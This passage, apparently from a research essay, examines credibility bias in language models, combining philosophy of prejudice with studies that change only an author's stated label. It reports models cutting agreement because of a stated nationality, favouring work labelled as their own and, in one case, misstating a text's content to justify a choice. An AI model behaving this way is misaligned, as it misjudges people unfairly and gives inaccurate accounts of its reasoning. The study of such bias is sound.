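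Hearers have to judge speakers quickly, and Fricker thinks a stereotype is a proper tool for this if it is a reliable generalisation about a group. If used car salesmen really are mostly dishonest, a customer who doubts an honest one is unlucky rather than prejudiced.

It is unclear whether a language model has anything like an affective investment. The definition of prejudice given earlier does not require one, so it can also cover models.

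Fricker also distinguishes between incidental and systematic injustice, which may matter more for models than for people. Journal referees who are prejudiced against a research method commit an incidental injustice, because their prejudice affects authors only in that setting. Racial prejudice causes systematic injustice because it affects a person at work, at school and in the courts. If many employers, schools and lenders use the same model, even an odd quirk in it could similarly affect a person in many parts of life.

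### When bad evidence supports a prejudice

Another philosopher, Endre Begby, argues that a person can hold a prejudice, and keep it after meeting counterexamples, without reasoning badly. He and Fricker disagree partly about what the word means. In *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, he defines a prejudice as a negative and false stereotype about a group, and doesn't mention resistance to evidence. But they also disagree about a case from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly.

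Solomon grows up in an isolated farming village. Everyone there tells him that women are worse than men at abstract thinking, and none of the women he knows shows any talent for it. Arpaly and Fricker agree that he is not yet at fault. He then goes to university and meets many women who are very good at abstract thinking. If he still believes what he was told after that, Fricker thinks his belief is a prejudice.

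Begby replies that Solomon's belief is about what is typical, so it allows for exceptions. Universities also select for intelligence, so Solomon would expect to meet clever women there even if his belief were true. He can learn as little about the average woman from them as he could learn about women's average height from a women's basketball team.

Silva (2018), in *A Bayesian explanation of the irrationality of sexist and racist beliefs*, accepts this point about the university but notes that Solomon also meets people elsewhere, such as on the bus. In Silva's example, Solomon starts out 95% confident that an intelligent person he meets at random is more likely to be a man than a woman. That 95% is divided among the possibilities that the chance of meeting a man is 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and the remaining 5% goes to an even chance. If half of the intelligent people Solomon then meets around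 town are women, his confidence should fall to about 49% after 42 meetings and below 10% after 152. It would stay the same only if he had started out completely certain, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 1.

According to Napolitano (2023) in *Prejudice, generics, and resistance to evidence*, Begby answers that most conversations on buses and in cafés reveal little about anyone's intelligence, and that a prejudiced society prevents many of the meetings that would reveal more. Napolitano adds that many stereotypes are beliefs about causes. Someone who thinks women are homemakers by nature can accept that most women have jobs. Counting examples will not refute such a belief, but evidence that there is no causal link should. For example, Solomon ought to reconsider if he learns that his village never taught girls mathematics.

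Begby's 2021 book, *Prejudice*, describes how testimony can block later correction. According to McKenna's review, Begby uses the term *evidential preemption* for cases where a speaker makes a claim and also warns that other people will deny it and are not to be trusted. Suppose a hearer is 70% confident in a claim, and then a newspaper that is 80% reliable denies it. The hearer's confidence should drop to 37%, but if they have accepted a warning that the newspaper's word is worthless, it stays at 70%. Begby argues that a hearer with good reason to believe the speaker's claim usually has good reason to believe the warning too.

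McKenna objects that Begby mainly shows that prejudiced beliefs would be justified under certain conditions, not how often they actually are. McKenna also sees some sense in faulting people whose beliefs about a subject are mostly false, even when those beliefs fit their evidence well.

A language model is in some ways like Solomon in his village, since its beliefs about groups come from text it did not choose. But this matters more to the question of blame than to whether anyone should fix the problem. In *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), a post on a Cardiff University blog, Begby argues that people can owe compensation or correction for harm they were not to blame for. The student who lost six points over a line about nationality has the same complaint whether or not the training text supported taking off the points.

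The debate also affects how to test for prejudice. A hearer who ignores a biased sample has done nothing wrong, so a fair test has to use evidence that the hearer has no good reason to discount, such as a random selection of a speaker's past claims.

### Too much credit

Fricker treats giving a speaker too much credibility as a lesser problem, because it usually helps the speaker and does not insult them as someone who knows things. In one of her exceptions, an admiring junior colleague lets down a professor who needs tough comments before a conference by going easy on the draft. A model that reviews famous authors too gently would fail them in the same way. Fricker also accepts that a lifetime of flattery could wrong a member of a ruling elite by making him extremely arrogant, though no single instance would.

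The philosopher José Medina argues that credibility is comparative, so giving some speakers too much credibility goes together with giving others too little. A simple calculation supports this for sources that contradict each other. Suppose two witnesses are each 70% reliable, and one says a shop was open while the other says it was closed. A hearer who started undecided should remain so. If the hearer wrongly rates the first witness at 90%, they become 79% confident that the shop was open. They then disbelieve the second witness, although they rated her reliability correctly. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) also argues that credibility can be a finite good, and that both deficits and excesses can wrong people. Fricker herself calls the *Mockingbird* trial a zero-sum contest between two people's words.

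Giving someone too much credibility can also harm them. In *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons* (2016), Emmalon Davis describes a man in a shop who asks another customer where to find dryer sheets. She tells him she doesn't work there, and he replies that he knows, but she's a woman. In another example, students stuck on an algebra problem turn to an Asian-American classmate because they have heard that Asian-Americans are good at maths. Davis also quotes the philosopher Uma Narayan, who describes students consulting her about Hindi films and South Indian goddess worship because she is Indian, though both subjects are far from her field.

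Davis argues that these hearers treat the speaker as interchangeable with anyone else from the same group. They welcome what she says on subjects they associate with the group, but she may find it hard to contribute as anything other than a representative of it. A model would make the same mistake if it gave extra weight to a reviewer's opinion of a curry recipe because the reviewer had an Indian surname.

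### Dislike, true averages and false averages

Economists usually classify discrimination by its cause. In Gary Becker's 1957 account of *taste-based discrimination*, employers treat a group worse because they dislike dealing with its members. In *statistical discrimination*, employers have no such dislike but cannot observe how productive each applicant is, so they rely on the average for the applicant's group. Edmund Phelps (1972) took the difference in averages as given. Kenneth Arrow (1973) showed that employers' expectations can create the difference, for example if members of a group have little reason to train for jobs that employers won't give them.

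Both statistical accounts assume that employers know the true averages. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, add the case in which employers are wrong about the averages. They reviewed economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that under 7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

Bohren and colleagues then ran an online hiring experiment. Hundreds of people took a test of 50 maths questions, and 577 others, acting as employers, each saw 20 of their profiles and offered wages. Employers offered Indian workers an average of 32.9 cents and American workers 30.7, although the Americans had done slightly better on the test. When asked, the employers guessed that Americans had scored 2.7 points lower than Indians. This mistaken belief more than accounts for the difference in pay, which could otherwise look like a dislike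 of Americans. After the employers learned the true averages, the gap in offers fell by about half.

Correcting a mistaken belief about group averages does not always help the lower-paid group. In one game, men had outscored women by an average of 3.3 points, but employers guessed a difference of only 1.9 and offered men about one cent more than women. After the employers saw the true averages, the gap in offers if anything widened. The sums were small, and real employers may respond differently.

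A language model could show dislike, without necessarily feeling it, by trusting a source less because of an identity label, regardless of how reliable it estimates the source to be. For example, it might judge two speakers equally likely to be right but still believe one of them less. In accurate statistical discrimination, the model would start with different reliability estimates for different groups, and those estimates would match the groups' records. A model's group averages could be false because its training text was skewed, or because they were true in training but no longer hold, as with Song and colleagues' invented shops.

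### A gap that should shrink

Suppose a city uses a model to rate the reliability of residents' reports of gas leaks. The model starts members of group A at 0.80 and members of group B at 0.70, as if it had already checked ten reports from each resident and found 8 right for A and 7 right for B. One resident from each group is then tracked, and they each get 36 of their next 40 reports right. Their estimates become 44/50, or 0.88, and 43/50, or 0.86, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02.

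With equal records, the gap halves after 10 checked reports and falls to a tenth of its original size after 90. The gap in how much each report counts shrinks more slowly, from 0.54 to 0.18 in log-odds after 40 reports.

A gap in credit that does not shrink is a sign of prejudice. The table compares three models that start with the same gap. The last two columns show separate tests, each beginning from the starting credit.

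| Cause of the gap | True averages (A, B) | Starting credit | After the model learns the true averages | After 36 of 40 right from each speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate averages | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.88, 0.86 |
| False averages | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.88, 0.86 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.10 for B | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.88, 0.78 |

The speakers' own records expose the fixed penalty but cannot separate true averages from false ones, which requires knowing how the groups really perform. (Telling these causes apart in real data takes more care.)

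A gap might also shrink very slowly because the model gives its starting figures too much weight. If they counted as 1,000 observations instead of ten, the same 40 reports would only reduce the gap to 0.096. Giving a starting figure more weight means assuming that the group's members are more alike. A starting figure of 0.80 worth ten observations allows for large differences between members, with a standard deviation of 0.12. At 1,000 observations, it implies that nearly every member is between 77% and 83% reliable. Few real groups are that uniform, and a hearer who assumes they are is treating people as interchangeable, which was Davis's complaint.

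A second gap to watch is between the two groups' starting figures for people new to the model. Solomon could respect every brilliant woman he knew, treat each as an exception and still start with a low estimate of the next one. If a fair sample of residents from group B proved as reliable as those from A, B's starting figure should rise too. A language model that retains nothing between conversations cannot make this correction by itself. Each member of B has to demonstrate their reliability again in every conversation, unless someone retrains the model or puts the records in its prompt.

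### May a hearer use accurate averages?

Even if the averages are accurate and the gap shrinks as it should, people from group B who have no record are believed less than people from group A. Philosophers disagree about whether this is acceptable when the groups are races or nationalities.

In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu discusses a club with 500 guests, five of them Black, and 50 staff, all Black. A member named Agnes sees a well-dressed Black man standing to one side and concludes that he works there. Going by the numbers, she has a 91% chance of being right. People readily believe it will rain when the forecast chance is 90%, yet Agnes seems to have done something wrong.

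Basu's explanation is a version of *moral encroachment*, the view that moral considerations can affect how much evidence a belief needs. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, a diner who merely dislikes nuts has enough evidence to believe it, but a diner with a deadly allergy does not. Basu argues that a belief about a person can also wrong that person, even if nobody acts on it. Agnes therefore needs stronger evidence for her belief about the man in the lobby than the forecast provides for a belief about the weather. This fits the common feeling that the man would have a complaint against Agnes.

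According to McKenna, Begby objects that some body of evidence could presumably meet even a higher threshold. Basu observes that people remain uncomfortable however high the percentage goes, which suggests that a higher threshold may not be the whole explanation. Thresholds also apply most naturally to outright belief. A hearer who only puts the probability at 91% has not obviously crossed one, though Basu thinks that even a thought of this kind can be insulting.

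Renée Bolinger and Sarah Moss defend a different version. As Basu summarises it, anyone who uses statistics about a group to draw a conclusion about a person must keep in mind that the person may be an exception, and forgetting this is both a moral and an intellectual failure. This is good advice on any view, and a hearer who treats 91% as certainty fails to follow it. Basu asks why it should apply only to statistics, and why people feel free to generalise about pit bulls. The law raises a similar puzzle. A court will not find that a blue bus hit someone merely because 80% of the city's buses are blue, but it will hear an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time.

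Georgi Gardiner rejects moral encroachment. Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), a podcast episode about her paper, summarises her view that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack evidence or rest on statistical mistakes, not because they are immoral. On this view, people should just follow the evidence properly. Agnes may well have failed to account for the man standing around with nothing to do. If staff are only a quarter as likely as guests to be doing that, the odds that he works there fall from 10 to 1 to 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. Many racist inferences probably fail in a similar way, but it is hard to be sure that all of them do. Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, argues that a history of racism can skew the evidence so that even a careful reasoner would arrive at a racist belief.

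Jessie Munton (2019) points out that people can learn an accurate statistic and still be wrong about where it applies. Suppose members of group B got only 70% of their gas leak reports right because the city's hotline operated only in group A's language. The figure is true of that hotline, but it would mislead a model that used it after the city hired interpreters, or one that applied it to B's reports about crime. Munton's account covers a lot of bad reasoning without appealing to morality. It is less useful for judging a hearer who applies a figure only where it holds, as Agnes arguably does with the people in her own club.

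An accurate stereotype therefore may not improve a judgment. Trakas (2025), in *Introduction to the book symposium*, describes the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot's view that whether it does depends on several factors. Puddifoot thinks a stereotype can fail to improve a judgment even if it is accurate and the hearer uses it only when the other evidence is ambiguous.

### Criteria for weighing a source fairly

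The least controversial condition is that a group's average must be relevant, meaning that it concerns the kind of claim being judged and adds something to what the hearer can already see. The nationality of the essay's author adds nothing because the marker can read the whole essay. The man looking for dryer sheets relies on an irrelevant trait, because being a woman doesn't indicate that someone knows the layout of the shop.

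The average also has to be accurate, so it should come from checked claims made under similar conditions. Philosophers disagree about how much accuracy matters. Begby thinks a person can use a false average blamelessly, and Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, argues against the idea that stereotypes are wrong because they are false. Bad evidence seems a weaker excuse for a model's developers than for Solomon, because they can often check the figures before anyone uses them.

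The individual's record must then take precedence over the average. Fricker and Silva would agree, and Begby accepts that enough encounters outside the university would require Solomon to change his mind. They disagree about how much evidence is needed and which evidence a person may reasonably explain away. A model that has 40 randomly chosen and checked reports in its prompt can reasonably explain away little of that evidence.

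A model should also credit a source in proportion to its reliability. If a source that is 70% reliable makes a claim the model considers 50% likely, staying at 50% ignores the report, which is far too harsh, and moving to 90% gives the source too much credit.

The most disputed question is whether some traits should be off limits even when all these conditions hold. Basu and Bolinger give reasons to think morality affects what people should believe about each other, while Gardiner thinks it does not. Begby takes a middle position, using the example of tools that predict reoffending. He finds it hard to see what is wrong, as a matter of evidence, with relying on them, but he considers the results unjust because white offenders are more likely than Black offenders to get lenient sentences. Someone who agrees with Gardiner about belief could accept this and support a rule against using race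 in certain decisions.

Such a rule often reduces accuracy only slightly. If the city's model ignored which of the two equally large groups residents belonged to, it would start everyone at 0.75. After each speaker had made 36 correct reports out of 40, it would rate both at 0.87, instead of 0.88 and 0.86. The error is largest for people with no record, whose estimates would be off by 0.05. Even that may not change the decision, since the city should send someone to check for a gas leak whether the caller is 70% or 80% reliable.

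## What happens when only the author's label is changed?

In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether a model is reacting to a text or to its author. A model that gives foreign students lower marks may be reacting to differences in the essays themselves. An attribution study rules this out by keeping the text fixed and changing only its stated source, so any consistent change in the model's judgment must come from the label.

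Varying only the author's label shows what caused a change in the model's judgment, but not whether the change was justified. That depends on what information the label could provide about the thing the model was judging.

### Statements from "a person from China"

Germani and Spitale tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large, all released between late 2024 and January 2025. Science Advances published the study in November 2025, and the method and figures below come from a preprint from that May. Each model first wrote 50 short statements on each of the 24 topics, giving its own position. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement on a scale from 0 to 1, once with no author stated and once with each of the nine stated authors, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The prompt stated the author with a phrase such as "written by a person from France",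 or by naming an AI model, usually not the one that had written the statement.

In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90%, partly because the models were rating what similar models had written as the right position. With agreement already this high, a label could lower ratings much more than it could raise them.

The label "a person from China" lowered agreement most in DeepSeek's model, the only Chinese model of the four. Its average agreement was 6.2 percentage points lower than in the blind condition. About half of that drop came from three topics: Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. On those three together, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points, Grok 2's by 14 and o3-mini's by 3. Mistral's fell by 5, which was not statistically significant.

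Ratings fell on only some topics when statements were attributed to a Chinese author, whereas general distrust of Chinese authors should have lowered them on every topic. The researchers saw no drop on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed about one point more with the supposed Chinese author than with an unnamed one. DeepSeek's ratings fell sharply for statements about media freedom but not for statements about regulating social media.

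The models' explanations suggest that they lowered their ratings when a statement didn't fit the views or policies they associated with the author's country. One statement, written by Grok 2, argued that Taiwan is a sovereign state. DeepSeek gave it 85% and praised its coherence when the author was "a person", but gave it 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. A defence of press freedom fell from 95% to 20% in the same way, and a pro-Ukrainian statement from 95% to 15%. Grok 2 gave 95% to a call for universal, publicly funded healthcare from "a person", and 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often drops this large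 happen.

In each case, the model seems to have compared the statement with the view it expected from someone of that nationality. Germani and Spitale argue that models judge the text against this expected view, and think this could come from associations in the training text or from later training that rewards models for repeating official positions on sensitive subjects. DeepSeek's score for a statement supporting Taiwan's independence also fell from 50% in the blind condition to 0% when the prompt said that DeepSeek itself had written it. DeepSeek again cited the One-China policy.

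The University of Zurich's news release on the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, says that DeepSeek's agreement fell by up to 75% on topics like Taiwan, and that agreement between models sometimes disappeared completely. The preprint describes agreement as generally high across conditions, with a few large exceptions. The two accounts are compatible if the 75% describes an extreme case, but someone who read only the release would probably overestimate the typical effect.

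### Disagreement or disbelief?

A rating of agreement can mix different judgments. A model that gives the Taiwan statement 0% might think the statement's factual claims are false, disagree with its opinion, or doubt that a Chinese person wrote it.

The attribution was false, so a reader could reasonably have doubted it. A reader who did should have ignored it and gone back to about 85%, the rating when the author was given as an unspecified person.

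Disbelief is also hard to justify, even if the model was right about what most Chinese authors think. As with the car seller who admits a fault, a statement against the speaker's expected slant usually deserves more weight. Suppose a Chinese author would defend Taiwan's independence 10% of the time if the case for it were good, and 2% of the time if it were bad. The defense would be surprising either way, but it is five times as likely if the case is good, so it should raise a reader's belief that the case is good from 50% to 83%. DeepSeek apparently treated the surprise as evidence against the statement.

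The remaining reading is that the drop reflects disagreement with the opinion. On the pessimists' view of moral testimony, the author's nationality should hardly affect that. The drop therefore looks unjustified on all three readings, but it is weak evidence that the models consider Chinese people unreliable. It looks more like the mistake Emmalon Davis described, treating a speaker as interchangeable with the rest of a group. A Chinese dissident could lose credit precisely for disagreeing with the government. The study also did not test whether contrary evidence would correct the effect, and resistance to such evidence is part of the definition of prejudice.

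### A Chinese surname on newer models

In October 2026, Popov ran a related test on three much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon (*Same Text, Different Filename*, 2026). The models marked the writing in four of Popov's unpublished texts from 0 to 10. Only the file name in the prompt changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model marked each text 152 times under each of six names.

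On average, Chen scored 0.05 points lower than Sergey with Claude and Gemini, and the same with GPT. Larger differences on individual texts partly cancel out in these averages. Gemini gave Chen 0.24 points more than Sergey for an answer to an economics exam question, but 0.35 less for an extract from a book. Claude gave Chen 0.22 more for the exam answer and 0.28 less for an article about junior chess.

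This makes a small average less reassuring. If a student's essay loses a third of a point because of a surname, an equal gain for somebody else's essay doesn't help that student. A study with only a few texts could also find a bias in either direction, depending on which texts it used. In a second experiment, with 90 AI-written texts and two more file names, Popov estimated that about 63% of the labels' effect stayed the same from one text to the next for GPT and Gemini, but only 18% for Claude.

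The label's effect can also depend on how the model receives the text. Adding Claude's name to the exam answer raised the mark Claude gave it by 0.7 points when the text was in the prompt, but lowered it by 0.3 when Claude read the text from an uploaded file. This comparison used only one model and one text.

These results do not show that newer models are free of the effect Germani and Spitale found. A surname is a weaker cue than a stated nationality, and a mark for writing is different from a rating of agreement. There is also no official Chinese position on junior chess for a model to compare the text with. Repeating the Taiwan test on current models would be more informative.

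### Human and AI authors

The label "AI" could matter more often than a nationality label, since models now judge so much text from other models. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested its effect in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Judges then chose which of two passages better matched a style such as Cockney or science fiction. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones, with the AI label on Queneau's passage and the human label on GPT-4's.

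In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 versions, and each judged the work of all 14 against Queneau's. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI's passage.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Shift from correct to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's passages | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's passages | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
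| 14 models, passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The first experiment tested 13 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. Every model shifted more than the people did, and the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, shifted most.

Because the two labels were swapped together, the 25.8-point shift combines any penalty for the AI label with any bonus for the human one, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed. Deference to a famous writer does not explain much of the shift. The first experiment's labels named Queneau, but the shift was about as large when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they said "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human".

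The reasons the models gave often changed with the labels. For the Cockney version, Queneau's translator used heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4 mostly added slang. With correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials, and one praised the translator's spelling as a deep commitment to the accent. With swapped labels, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39, and another model called the translator's version nearly incomprehensible. The models gave these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not be what caused the choices.

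The lipogram had to avoid the letter "e", a rule that the translator's version followed and GPT-4's broke nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when they were swapped, and one model wrongly claimed that this version contained no "e". People chose it less often when the labels were swapped, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31. The numbers are small, but whether a text contains a letter is not a matter of taste and does not depend on who wrote it.

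Asking a model to choose between two texts can also make a slight preference look large. If it would score two passages 7.0 and 7.1 without labels, a label that adds 0.2 points to the first reverses its choice. This may be why studies that use ratings find much smaller effects. In Germani and Spitale's data, three of the four models rated statements attributed to "an LLM" 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points lower than in the blind condition, while o3-mini rated them 0.6 points higher. In Popov's second experiment, all three newer models scored AI-written texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower out of 10 when the file name contained an AI model's name than when it contained a person's. On Popov's own human-written texts, Claude slightly favoured the AI names.

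### People swayed more than models

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of the literary study's result. They showed 505 American adults comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. Each person saw either one of four labels on every comment (human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance) or no label, and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5.

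People rated the fallacious comments about 3.4 on average when the label said a human wrote them, with or without AI help, compared with 2.4 without a label and 2.5 with the AI label. Labels made little difference to the ratings of sound comments. People who saw either human label also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels. The labels had a small overall effect on their ratings, but no two labels differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The models also penalised fallacies about equally under every label. This held when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or to act as expert evaluators.

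Models were about two and a half times as sensitive to the label as people in one study and much less sensitive in the other. The difference may be partly because the models in Nahar and colleagues' study were mostly newer, but the tasks also differed. Their models rated one comment at a time, and a small preference has little effect on such a rating. Identifying a fallacy is also less a matter of taste than judging literary style, though clear standards do not always protect a model from the label's influence, as the lipogram showed. The fallacy study may also have missed shifts as small as Popov's, which took 152 repetitions per text and label to measure. Nahar and colleagues limit their conclusion to fallacies in short comments.

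### "Your own" work

Newer models can still react strongly to a label when the task is subjective. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model repeatedly picked 20 story ingredients, such as events and settings, from a list of 200. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. No model wrote any prose, so a judge could not recognise its own writing style.

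In the blind condition, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average than others' selections. This apparent favouritism disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge marked, and left out two models that gave almost everything similar marks.

The researchers then picked selections that each judge had rated about equally in the blind condition, and labelled them either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, whoever had really made them. All ten models showed a gap in this direction, but their ratings changed in different ways. Compared with its blind ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its marks for work labelled as its own and didn't change its marks for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered its marks for work labelled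 as another model's. Most of the other models raised their marks for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

The effect was smaller when the models judged full research proposals. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.1. A general preference for their own work would not explain the lower feasibility score. The models may associate their own work with exciting but impractical ideas, though the study did not test this.

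Both labels in this study referred to AI, so a preference for human authors cannot explain the gap. The choice of AI label evidently matters too. Germani and Spitale found that on the origin of COVID-19, Mistral agreed 98% with statements labelled as its own and about 95% with those labelled as other models'. But across all topics, three of their four models agreed less with statements labelled as their own than with unlabelled ones. Models do not always favour their own name, and asking them how much they agree with a text may produce a different result from asking them to grade it.

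### Answers from experts and other models

The labels so far carried little or no information about the quality of the text. "Expert" is different because experts tend to be right more often than other people. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave yes/no questions to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. They added a sentence to the prompt saying, for example, that nine domain experts had all answered no. Other versions attributed the answers to friends or other LLMs, and the group had one, three, five or nine members. The stated answer was right half the time, at random.

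The table shows how often the models were wrong on their own and how often they were wrong when nine sources had all given the wrong answer. The first column gives the range across the four models, and the other columns give averages.

| Questions | No stated answer | Nine LLMs, all wrong | Nine experts, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16% | 37% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 16% | 39% |
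| Moral judgment | 13–38% | 39% | 64% |

Friends had about the same effect as other LLMs. Correct experts helped the models for the same reason that wrong ones hurt them.

This is clear evidence of source sensitivity, but following experts who are wrong is not in itself a mistake. The models had no way to detect that the answers were random, and a person who heard that nine experts agreed would also have good reason to reconsider.

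For Llama, the researchers could also measure the shift in log-odds towards the stated answer, which makes it possible to estimate how much weight each source received. On reading questions where the stated answer was wrong, nine experts moved the model by 7.97, nine LLMs by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. Per source, that is 0.89, 0.41 and 0.26. By the formula for yes/no questions, these are the right weights for independent sources that are correct 71%, 60% and 56% of the time. (The calculation treats the probability of an answer as the model's belief, which may not be quite right.)

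A reliability of 71% is not too high an estimate for an expert. For an LLM, 60% looks too low, since the four models answered 88% to 90% of these questions correctly on their own. But nine LLMs may make the same mistakes. If they all did, their nine answers should count as one, which is worth about 2.0 at 88% reliability, and a step of 3.70 would be too large. The experts may also share mistakes, since the prompt did not indicate whether they had answered independently.

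The reading questions came with a passage, so a capable model should have had less need of anyone's opinion. Nine wrong experts had their largest absolute effect on the moral questions, although the prompt did not say what a domain expert in morality is, and pessimists would object to deferring to one at all. The models were also less accurate on these questions to begin with, so they had more reason to defer.

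In a second experiment, one person and one LLM disagreed. The models rarely changed their original answer. When the person was an expert, they changed it on 7% to 13% of questions, and 81% to 95% of those changes were towards the expert, depending on the type of question. When the person was a friend, only 28% to 40% of the changes were towards the friend, and the rest were towards the LLM. This suggests that the models were following expertise rather than favouring humans over AI. But the study had no AI expert, so it cannot show whether a model would defer as much to a specialist program, such as one built to read medical scans.

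### The author's university

A university's name falls between a nationality and a statement of expertise, since it gives some evidence of the author's training and resources. In *Prestige over merit*, GPT-4o-mini acted as a journal editor and a reviewer for ten recent papers from the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers combined 40 invented author names with four real universities: Harvard, Stanford, and a much less prestigious public university in the same state as each. The model had recognised who had really written six of the papers, so the researchers altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer did. They collected 402,500 responses.

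The editor scored papers from the less prestigious universities 1.0% lower, and the reviewer scored them 0.6% lower. The share of papers the reviewer recommended rejecting rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, which was only just statistically significant. Differences by the authors' gender and race were even smaller on average, though women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

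Whether an author was named made more difference than which university was listed. Naming an author lowered recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, so even papers from the less prestigious universities did better on average than anonymous ones. Popov also found that texts with a person's name scored higher than texts with none. Leaving out the name can evidently affect the score, so a blind score is not always what a model would give if it ignored the author.

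These effects are small and come from a single model released in 2024. The papers had also already passed peer review at a selective journal. The researchers expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers, where a small change in score can alter the decision. They also cite two audits with similar results. In one, models rated more than 1,000 economics papers higher when they carried the names of elite institutions or top male authors than when they were anonymous. In the other, nine models consistently favoured highly ranked institutions when reviewing machine-learning papers.

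*Prestige over merit* argues that the penalty is a bias because the papers were identical, so the university's name carried no information about the work. This is right for the writing and reasoning, but less obviously so for the experiments, which a reviewer has to take partly on trust. A well-equipped laboratory might be more likely to have run them properly.

But if that were the model's reason, the penalty should be largest in fields that depend on laboratories. Instead, the editor's scores fell most in the social sciences, by 1.7%, compared with 1.1% in biology and 0.5% in the physical sciences. According to the paper, outsiders can often check social science from public data. With only three or four papers per field, this pattern is only suggestive.

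To look for false assumptions about group averages, the researchers also asked a different OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write 8,000 CVs for the same invented academics. It gave permanent posts far more often to people at Harvard and Stanford, although such posts are actually more common at universities that do less research. If GPT-4o-mini makes similar errors, its penalty may be partly what Bohren and colleagues call inaccurate statistical discrimination, and correcting them might reduce the penalty.

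## Do models set aside some people's reports because of who they are?

When a model marks an essay, it can weigh the text itself against any label attached to it. It has much less to go on when it assesses a witness's report. If a caller says that a street smells of gas, a description of the caller might affect how far the model believes the report. Arnold and colleagues measured this effect in October 2026, in an experiment that changed only the description of the person making the report.

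### A game with two urns

In real life, nobody knows exactly how much a report should count, and people from different groups may report different things. Arnold and colleagues avoided both problems by using the two-urn game mentioned earlier, where the right answer can be calculated. One urn holds mostly red chips, and the other holds the same share of blue chips. The prompt gives the model this share, the prior probability that the chips come from the mostly red urn, and the colour of one chip drawn from the urn in use. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and announces its colour. This participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model is not told this.

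The model first works out a belief from the chip it has seen. It then states how reliable it thinks the participant is, with a short explanation, and finally combines the two. If a share p of the red urn's chips are red, and the participant tells the truth with probability q, a report of "red" should raise the log-odds of the red urn by

log( [(1−p) + q(2p−1)] / [p − q(2p−1)] ).

The top of the fraction is the probability of hearing "red" if the urn is the red one, and the bottom is the same probability if the urn is the blue one. With urns split 70 to 30, as in the earlier example, a report from a participant who is 80% reliable gives a step of 0.49.

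The participant had one of 22 descriptions:

- One was simply "another participant".
- Four added an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed, being tall or arriving late.
- Nine added a single word for a race, ethnicity or nationality, such as Black, white, Indigenous or French.
- Eight combined Black or white with male or female, and with professor or elementary-school pupil.

Arnold and colleagues ran each description 30 times on ten configurations. A configuration is a model at a given *reasoning effort*, the setting for how much it reasons before answering. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, each at low and high effort. They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 at its default setting and Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort. They ran 6,600 sessions in English across all ten configurations and another 2,760 in Spanish on the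 four OpenAI ones.

### Declining and distrusting

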